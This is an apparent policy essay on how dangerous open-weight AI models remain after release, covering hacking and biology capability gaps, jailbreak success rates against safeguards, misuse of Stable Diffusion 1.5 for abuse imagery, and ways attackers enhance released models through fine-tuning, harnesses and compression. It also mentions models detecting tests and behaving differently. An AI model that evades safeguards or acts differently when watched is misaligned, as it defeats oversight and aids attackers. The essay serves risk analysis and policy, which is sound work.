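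Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and reported a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*, 2026). That is close to CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), classes it with Mythos Preview as a model that can build a complete attack on its own. The paper also cites a September assessment by CAISI that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

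GLM-5.3 again looks further behind on long attacks. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents and required several dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec says Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. So GLM-5.3 seems to be about four months behind at building an exploit and perhaps eight at carrying out a whole intrusion. Epoch's figure of six to seven months falls between the two.

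Moonshot built the next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by training Kimi K3 further (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The company says it reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The evidence for this is Moonshot's own statement. If it is right, the best open-weight model overall is not the best one for hacking, and the lag for hacking is longer than Raschka's three-month general lag. But attackers can still download GLM-5.3, so Moonshot's change does not reduce the hacking ability already available to them.

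### Biology

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. One test covered the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biologists usually learn in the lab. By Zhang's account, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models, open or closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. But other downloadable models already performed similarly on this test, so the marginal risk was probably small.

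The gap was still small in 2026. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI did not test whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions correctly, but it ran two general science tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and three leading closed models scored between 91 and 96. Scores that high leave little room for a gap to appear. On harder olympiad problems in the same sciences, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and the closed models scored 79 to 83.

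In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall. If GLM-5.2 also matches GPT-5.2 in biology, then since June 2026 anyone has been able to download a model equally close to giving novices that help. How much this matters depends on whether models at that level actually help people in a laboratory.

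### Why a test score is weak evidence of real help

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test designed to measure hands-on knowledge. The nonprofit Active Site then tested whether AI models help novices in a laboratory by asking 153 of them to attempt five biology tasks. Some could use a leading model from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In each group, 5 to 7 percent completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful source.

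The two results are compatible because the virology test starts from a well-described problem, whereas a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and then carry out the advice skilfully. Transformer also reports that when experts probed newer models, the models sped up experts' work but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. Most of the specialists it interviewed worry more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about amateurs.

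The laboratory trial is weak evidence of safety, too. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also used models that are now more than a year old and did not include the experts whom models seem to help most.

Tests also leave out much of what an attacker has to do. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made sarin in 1995 but released it on the Tokyo subway by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips, and killed far fewer people than it could have. Most biology tests cover design and production but little of delivery, where a model's help with planning might matter more. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Researchers have few real biological attacks to check the scores against, since there have been fewer than two dozen or so. Hacking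 is easier to judge because they can compare test results with many real attacks.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In biology, it is doubtful that tests can show even danger, because a model can outscore virologists and still fail to help a beginner.

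This uncertainty affects estimates of the lag less than estimates of the danger. The lag is measured by comparing two models on the same test, so the comparison still holds if the test exaggerates the usefulness of both equally. But if closed models are better at something the test leaves out, such as guiding a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, the lag in real help would be longer than the lag in test scores, as it seems to be for long hacking attacks.

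### Safeguards

CAISI measured the closed models' hacking ability with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. That is the right way to compare capability, but ordinary users get these models with the safeguards on.

Some open-weight models refuse harmful requests too. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an attack but didn't mention a victim. Defenders also build attacks to learn how serious a flaw is, so it is hard to train a model to refuse such requests without making it less useful to them. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though fewer than other Chinese models.

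Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint assessment. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that never worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but SaferAI found a similar contrast. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

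All these figures understate how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because they count refusals that a user with the weights can remove.

Closed models vary as well. The Next Web notes that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose prompts for getting around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until the developers block these prompts, a criminal who knows one doesn't need to wait for an open-weight model.

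## Does a model become less dangerous when better models exist?

Better models soon overtake any open-weight release. Whether this makes the older model less dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Some harms depend on relative capability, because the attacker has to beat an opponent who is also improving. A program that writes spam must get past a spam filter, and each improvement in the filter makes the program less useful. Other harms depend on a fixed level of capability, and a model that reaches that level stays good enough for the task no matter what other models can do.

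How dangerous a model is depends as much on its target's defenses as on its own abilities. A ten-year-old chess program loses to today's best program but still beats any person who plays without a computer's help. An old hacking model may be useless against a company that checks its software with the newest models, but as effective as ever against one that has updated nothing since the model came out.

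### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner makes a related distinction between two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems of the moment, whatever they can do. A government that wants to track AI progress has a frontier target, and it can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a specific level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

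A given level of AI capability gets harder to control every year because reaching it keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could track the material, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's distinction is about whom a government would have to control. For hacking, that question has a different answer from the question of what makes an attack succeed. Breaking into the power grid takes a fixed level of skill only while the grid's software stays the same. The required level rises when engineers repair the software, so over several years the harm depends on relative capability, provided the engineers do the work. The required level is harder to raise for smallpox because the virus and the human body stay the same.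 A society can only make the materials harder to get or prepare vaccines and treatments.

### Why the leaders usually get there first

The idea that defenders can stay ahead assumes that somebody has a stronger model than the attacker. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is usually so. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on computing to train a model. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and training algorithms turn the operations into performance:

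*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, the cost of reaching a given performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

The access effect can be very large. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched GPT-2 on 22 tests for about $73, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

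Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each model, a follower spends $10 million, and the cost of training a given model falls 2.5-fold a year for both. The follower can match the leader's present model once its cost has fallen 100-fold, which takes about five years (ln 100 / ln 2.5). By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $100 billion to train today, so the follower is still about five years behind.

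Real open-weight developers trail the leaders by only months, because they spend far more than this follower and learn from the leaders. Publishing the weights removes even that wait, since users then need only enough computing power to run the model. This most helps people who can use a model but could not have built it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone".

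Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to need high performance, so the developers that spend the most should discover them first, but they allow for exceptions. The protein-prediction program AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and other specialised tools that need similarly little computing could help someone design a biological weapon. A leading developer may also fail to notice a dangerous capability until its model is in public use.

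If the leader does notice, it can use its stronger model for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues name several conditions for this to work. The leader's model must be far enough ahead, which is more likely against a lone criminal than a state. The defenders need legal permission to act, because an automatic defence may have to enter sensitive networks or read private messages. The field must not favour attackers too strongly; for example, even a very good protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

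The value of a lead also depends on how much a gain in performance matters for the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a newer one can barely improve on them. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. In share trading, by contrast, a program that is slightly slower than its rivals may miss nearly all the profit. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give chess as another case where a small advantage brings a large reward. Better models should therefore reduce the danger of an older one much more for misuse that resembles trading than for misuse that resembles reading digits.

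### GPT-2

GPT-2 was the first language model whose developer publicly held it back for fear of misuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. At the time, it released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the largest.

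OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time, in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the pauses gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size before the next came out.

The full model was poor by current standards. OpenAI said it usually took a few tries to get a good passage, that only about half the passages were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Seven years later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

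Some research supported OpenAI's fears. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cites a Cornell University experiment in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles from a set of samples, much as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

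Detection depended on how capable the detector was relative to the model that wrote the text, and detectors were not clearly ahead. OpenAI built one that recognised about 95 percent of the text from the full GPT-2 model, but it thought a usable system would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect.

Even so, when OpenAI announced the full model that November in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it said it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the model was also achieving less by then, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two master's students at Brown University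 who published their own copy to show that partial release was futile.

The timing suggests that GPT-2 posed little danger even before better models arrived. OpenAI found no misuse in the months when the released versions were still new, before obsolescence could have had much effect. It thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably. A spammer today has no reason to choose GPT-2 over a newer model, so GPT-2's marginal risk is now close to zero. But we can't infer from this case that obsolescence would reduce the risk as much for a model that people had been using to cause harm.

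### Stable Diffusion 1.5

People caused harm with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022 that generates pictures from written descriptions. It belongs to a family of models trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in that dataset.

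Stanford researchers identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the training dataset, published a cleaned version in 2024. One of the researchers, David Thiel, praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the models already trained on the old data, since cleaning the dataset does not change them.

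Clean data may not have been enough anyway. In a passage in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned*, the Stanford researchers point out that a model can combine what it learned separately about children and about sexual activity. They thought the abuse images probably still had some influence, especially on pictures of particular victims.

In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face and said that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the model remained on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Other users put copies back on Hugging Face. The page for one copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the file as identical to the one Runway had hosted and the model as "several major generational upgrades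 behind".

Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept its users after it fell behind newer models. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *Image Generation* list showed 1.51 million recent downloads for its most popular copy, about 17 times the 86,500 for its much newer successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

Most of those downloads may be innocent. The best evidence on misuse comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to remove it. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as still "the tool of choice" for offenders who make such imagery with AI. These systems run on the offender's own computer, accept any request and have no moderation. Users of some dark-web forums fear that the companies behind cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine could trace them, so they advise each other not to use those services for this purpose,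 and some forums ban anyone who tries.

These offenders knowingly accept weaker tools. IWF cites an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial cloud systems, but a better model is no substitute if it might expose its user to the police. However, IWF's finding covers open models in general. The evidence about version 1.5 consists of the older Stanford research and the download counts, which do not record what people made.

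Offenders do take up newer technology when they can use it safely. IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, so newer tools probably account for most of that increase. Users of one dark-web forum are looking forward to AI agents that could produce whole films for people with no editing skills, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*.

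IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 AI-generated pictures in 2025, about 1 percent of the abuse images the charity recorded that year. Much more circulates in private, where IWF can't see it. Newer tools have made the imagery more realistic and more extreme, so the harm keeps growing as models improve. But the older model can still do everything it could do in 2022.

### How long people keep downloading old models

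The survival of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is unusual but not unique. The most downloaded version of GPT-2 is the smallest, which OpenAI thought harmless enough to publish at once. It had 10.1 million downloads in a single month in mid-2026, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*. The largest version, which OpenAI withheld the longest, had about 142,900, according to DEV.co's *gpt2-xl*.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Programmers use the small GPT-2 in tutorials and to test software, and a program that fetches the file again on every run can add many downloads a day. The counts are good evidence that a model is still available and still built into other people's software, but poor evidence of how much anyone misuses it.

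On Hugging Face, people ignore most models from the start and keep using a few for years. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the site's models have fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the top 200 account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Meta released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2024, and people downloaded them more than 500 million times in 2025, according to AI World. Hugging Face's own review of January to August 2026 found that no model released that year had reached the top 25 by downloads, as summarised in the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

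New models have had less time to collect downloads, which explains part of this pattern. Most downloads are also of small models: those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and they are far too weak to carry out a cyberattack. The largest open-weight models may lose users faster, since people who pay for the computing to run them have more reason to want the best available. These models are too new for anyone to know whether they will still be in use after four years, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 is.

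### Why a safer model may not replace an older one

Suppose an offender has a model that works and a better one appears. Switching is worthwhile only if

*V*(new) − *V*(old) > *C*,

where *V* is how useful the offender finds each model's results, and *C* is the cost of switching. That cost includes getting around the new model's safeguards, the risk of leaving traces with its developer, the price of more powerful hardware, and the work of rebuilding anything that fits only the old model.

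For a harm that needs only a fixed level of capability, both models are good enough, so the left side is small and even a small *C* keeps the offender on the old model. When the offender is up against improving defenders, *V*(old) falls towards zero and the offender will accept a high *C*. Stronger safeguards on new models raise *C*. They can keep offenders away from new capabilities, but they also give offenders another reason to stay with the old model, and they don't reduce what it can do.

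For image models, much of the difficulty of switching to a newer model comes from add-ons made for the old one. The most common kind, a LoRA, is a small file of extra layers that changes what a model produces without changing its original weights. People make LoRAs for particular art styles, objects or faces, and offenders make them for abuse imagery, including imagery of known victims. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such custom models on one dark-web forum.

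A LoRA is an add-on that works only with the kind of model it was trained for. The University of Virginia's *Image generation guide*, written for students in 2026, says that Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the internal design of earlier versions. An add-on made for the old layers can't attach to the new model. The guide calls one early image model "tiny by modern standards" but still useful, because it has the largest collection of add-ons ever built. Each new add-on makes the old model more useful and harder to give up.

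Users also work to preserve these collections. In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Newer models with tighter rules have tended not to attract the same following. Civitai later announced that it would remove sexual images made with certain Stability AI models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It expected to remove fewer than 6,000 images and said the 563 affected add-ons and other derivatives had seen "very limited use". The rules may not be the only reason, since people might have preferred other models for their quality or speed.

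Old models can lose users when the improvement is large enough. Stable Diffusion XL, which came between the two generations and makes much sharper pictures, had 1.78 million recent downloads in March 2026, slightly more than the leading copy of version 1.5. The Virginia guide calls Stable Diffusion XL the practical standard for many uses. But anyone can download that model too, so an offender who switches to it gains a better tool.

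### Stronger models

An old hacking model should lose its users faster than an old image model. Intruders have a strong reason to replace a tool that fails against updated software, but people who make abusive images have no such reason, because their victims have no defence that improves with time. If software makers use newer models to find and fix flaws, a hacking model such as GLM-5.3 will face harder targets in 2028 than it did at its release. This prediction rests on how the two harms work, and the histories of GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion cannot test it directly because neither model could attack computer networks.

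The image case is a better guide to hacking when defenders don't update their software. A clinic that runs the same unpatched software for years is like the chess player without a program. A two-year-old model is good enough for an attacker who wants that clinic's data, and a newer closed model that monitors its users is a worse choice for the same reason that cloud image services are.

Biology looks more like the image case. If a released model can guide someone through making a known pathogen, it will still be able to do so in 2030, because the steps will not have changed. Better models could help people develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, but these protect people only if somebody manufactures the vaccines and builds the detection systems. Nine months without apparent misuse would also be less reassuring than they were for GPT-2, because criminals send spam every day, while biological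 attacks are rare in any case and a single one could be a catastrophe.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 also lasted because it runs on an ordinary home computer, while the strongest open-weight models of 2026 need expensive hardware. That barrier weakens as computing gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. Running AISI's long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46 in 2026. If that trend continues and hosting companies pass on the savings, the same attack with the same model will cost about $23 in 2028 and less than $12 in 2030.

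## How does a released model change after its release?

An open-weight model can become more dangerous after release even though the published file stays the same. Computing gets cheaper, and users can train the model further, build better software around it, and apply methods that nobody knew when the developer tested it. A test on release day therefore gives a lower bound on what people will eventually do with the model. Some measures make a released model harder to get or run, and they work best on models too large to run on a personal computer.

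### Further training

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, and the model card *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the newer model's gains to post-training. GLM-5.3 improved a little at finding software flaws, scoring 84.5 percent on the CyberGym test, up from GLM-5.2's 77.2 percent. It improved much more at building attacks, solving 105 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai says hacking ability developed faster than it expected.

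GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so people who downloaded it then already had the base of a model more than three times as good at building attacks. They lacked Z.ai's post-training, which few outsiders could repeat in full, although another AI company or a government probably could.

Smaller gains take very little compute. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, with the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100 chips running for one hour and no help from human experts or stronger models. On hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students, that much compute raised the model's success rate by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline.

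The researchers tried five methods. Only one changed the model's weights, by fine-tuning it on its successful attempts at practice puzzles. The other four were to give the model more attempts at each puzzle, let it work longer on each attempt, have it rewrite its instructions after a failure, and have it redesign its own workflow. Hacking suits all five because nobody has to grade the attempts when success is obvious, as it usually is when the code breaks or the locked file opens.

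More attempts bring diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues note that the average success rate after *k* attempts often follows a curve of the form

*R*(*k*) ≈ exp(−*c* / *k*ᵇ),

where *c* and *b* are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. If *c* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.5, the model solves 30 percent of tasks with one attempt, 55 percent with four and 74 percent with sixteen.

Repeated attempts also need a target that the attacker can reset. A thief can try any number of passwords on a stolen file, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. An attacker facing a target that locks has to practise on a copy first, and the gain measured in the laboratory probably overstates the gain in a real attack.

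Further training can also remove a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital or a hobbyist could therefore unintentionally publish a version with weaker safeguards.

### Better software around the model

A model on its own only produces text. To look for flaws, it needs a program that gives it tools, splits the job into steps and checks the results. Programmers call this program a harness, and they can improve it for years after the weights are released.

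*We have Mythos at Home* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, compares how well models and harnesses find a common web flaw that lets a user see somebody else's records by changing an identifying number in a request. It reports F1 scores, which fall when a tool misses real flaws or raises false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent with only a prompt, Anthropic's Claude Code scored 32 percent, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61 percent. Semgrep's system beat GLM-5.2 by 14 to 22 points, a wider gap than the 7 points between GLM-5.2 and Claude Code. But Semgrep sells that system, and part of its advantage may come from the models inside it.

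A harness can't make up for a model that is too weak to use it. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the security engineer Niels Provos describes a workflow that let the open-weight GLM-5.1 find previously unknown flaws. A smaller model that might have run on a desktop computer could not carry out the workflow, so Provos had to run GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's machines.

Stronger models can also get stuck partway. The internet company Cloudflare ran Claude Mythos Preview and other frontier models in the same harness, according to a report quoted by the blogger ndurner. The other models found interesting flaws and described them well, but stopped before working out whether an attacker could exploit them. Mythos Preview went on to link the pieces into an attack. This resembles the difference between short tasks and long attacks in AISI's tests, and suggests better software closes more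 of the gap in finding flaws than in carrying out whole attacks.

Newer models seem to need less of this support. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Winfunc, which runs an automated system for finding flaws, has been removing detailed instructions because current models can work out the steps themselves. If so, a good harness helps an old model more than a new one, and a released model can partly catch up with its successors.

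A new open-weight release can also make an older one more useful, because users can combine the two models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 on ten simulated break-ins. The two models approached the problems differently, so each succeeded where the other had failed, and together they matched Claude Opus 4.7. The pair had twice as many tokens as either model had alone, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

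### Later discoveries

Some abilities are present in a model before anyone knows how to draw them out. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, no public model had been trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released one, o1-preview, two months later. By February 2025, researchers had used a dataset called s1 to show that about 1,000 worked examples could teach an existing open-weight model to reason this way. Anyone with enough computing power could then have given Llama the same training, so no test in July 2024 could have shown everything that its weights made possible. This added little danger in Llama's case, because DeepSeek-R1 was already available and reasoned well.

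People can also use newer AI systems to change older ones. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research group GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that a coding agent helped a person with no biology background alter a released biology model, though they think the risk of misuse is low. A safeguard that relies on such changes being difficult weakens as coding agents improve, even if nobody changes the model.

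A developer can't add controls after publishing the weights, so Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to set more cautious limits for their tests than closed developers do. It is hard to say how much more cautious those limits should be. Post-training more than tripled one GLM score in about two months, but no amount of software could make GPT-2 a competent hacker. The people best able to improve an old model can usually start from a newer one instead, so later gains matter most when the old model is still the best available for a purpose. GLM-5.3 may be the best available for hacking if Moonshot did weaken that ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

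### Falling costs

*The Price of Progress* (2025) used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to estimate that, for frontier models, the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. If the price of hacking fell at the same rate, an attack that cost AISI $46 with GLM-5.2 in 2026 would cost $5 to $9 a year later.

GLM-5.2 itself will not get cheaper to run that quickly. Faster chips and competition between hosting companies reduce the cost of running old weights, but part of the measured fall in cost comes from newer models that reach the same score with less computing. Those models make the capability cheaper for everyone, and the danger they add comes from their own release, not GLM-5.2's.

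Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A copy of Epoch's text on Longterm Wiki gives the delay as 6 to 12 months for a gaming card costing under $2,500. If that trend holds, a model with the general ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would run on a gaming computer by about April 2027.

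That date is probably too early for hacking. Epoch warns that developers tune small models to particular tests more often than they do large ones, so small models may take longer to catch up in real work than on tests. Provos's failure with a small model fits this warning. The small models that have caught up are also separate from the large ones, and a large open-weight model stays large unless somebody compresses it.

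### Who can run GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but both use only a small part of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model that has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and selects 16 at a time. Including the parts that are always in use, about 104 billion parameters are active. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. The main obstacle to running such a model is therefore having enough fast memory to hold all of it.

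Compression, or quantization, reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 2-bit number only four, so the compressed model makes small errors throughout. Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, publishes compressed versions and checks how often each one ranks the same next token first as the original. The table draws on Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and *Kimi K3*.

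| Version | Memory needed | Same top choice of token |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 4-bit | 475 GB | 94% |
| GLM-5.3, 2-bit | 245 GB | 79% |
| GLM-5.3, 1-bit | 223 GB | 73% |
| Kimi K3, full precision | 1,600 GB | 100% |
| Kimi K3, 2-bit | 880 GB | 90% |
| Kimi K3, 1-bit | 610 GB | 79% |

A determined individual can run GLM-5.3 at home by using a lower-precision version. The 8-bit version needs 810 GB of memory, which would fill ten H100s and part of an eleventh. The 2-bit version fits on a Mac Studio with 256 GB, or on two of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop machines. The 4-bit version loses much less accuracy than the 2-bit version and fits in 512 GB, which is the most that well-equipped personal computers have, according to AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

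Kimi K3 is much harder to run. Moonshot adapted it to work with 4-bit weights during post-training, which left less precision to remove, and even the smallest version in the table exceeds 512 GB. Unsloth suggests linking a Mac Studio to a second machine. A commenter in the Hugging Face discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* estimates that the uncompressed model needs about 21 H100s, or 16 linked DGX Sparks. Companies, universities, governments and some criminal groups can afford that hardware, but most individuals can't.

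Speed is another limit. Unsloth expects Kimi K3 to generate about 20 tokens a second on Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one long simulated attack. If the model wrote a tenth of those tokens and read the rest, the writing alone would take nearly six days at that speed, and longer on desktop machines.

Agreement on the next token is also only a rough measure of ability. Two different words may work equally well, so a model with 79 percent agreement may have lost less than a fifth of its skill. But errors accumulate over a long attack, so a heavily compressed model may explain a flaw well and still fail partway through an intrusion.

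Compression methods also improve after a release. Unsloth compared its 594 GB compressed version of Kimi K3 with a slightly larger one by another group, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The original model scored 1.46, Unsloth's version 2.58 and the other group's 54.56. Unsloth was evaluating its own product, but the large gap suggests that a better method can make the same weights usable on hardware where an earlier attempt failed.

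### Removing the files

Hosting sites can delete a model, but copies spread within days. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on August 25, 2026. By September 2, the main version had 94,403 downloads on Hugging Face and Unsloth's compressed files had 74,544, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and several other groups had posted their own compressed versions. The model card has since listed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. One person may download a model many times, but a few surviving copies are enough for people to start distributing a deleted model again, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

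A model's size doesn't stop people from copying it. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes and fits on a single 2-terabyte drive. Removal from download sites makes modified versions without safeguards harder to find. It would have the best chance of stopping a model's spread in the first hours, before many people have finished downloading, but developers rarely discover a serious danger that soon.

### Licences

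Licences work on companies that can be sued, and recent ones are aimed mostly at companies that host models for customers. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have adopted permissive terms while leading Chinese developers have tightened theirs. GLM-5.3's licence requires a hosting company whose group has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the threshold for Kimi K3 is $20 million, above which a hosting company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

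These terms could help if developers required hosting companies to watch for abuse in return for permission. Z.ai could require this because it decides what its review covers. But the $10 billion threshold exempts all but the largest hosting companies, and anyone who runs the model privately can ignore the terms. GLM-5.2 also remains available under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition.

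### Duties on cloud providers

The hardware that Kimi K3 needs pushes most users towards hosting companies. According to Willison, seven providers were already offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights, most of them at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Renting costs little, but the provider handles every request, so a law could require providers to verify customers, look for signs of attacks and close abusers' accounts. That would restore some of the monitoring that the developer gave up at release.

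Such a law would have two large gaps. A customer turned away by one provider can look for a laxer one, perhaps in another country, so the law needs wide coverage. A customer can also rent bare machines and load their own copy of the model. The cloud company would know who is paying and how many chips are running, but it may not see what the model is asked to do. Checking the identity of customers who rent many chips would still deter some of them, but not those who use stolen accounts or front companies.

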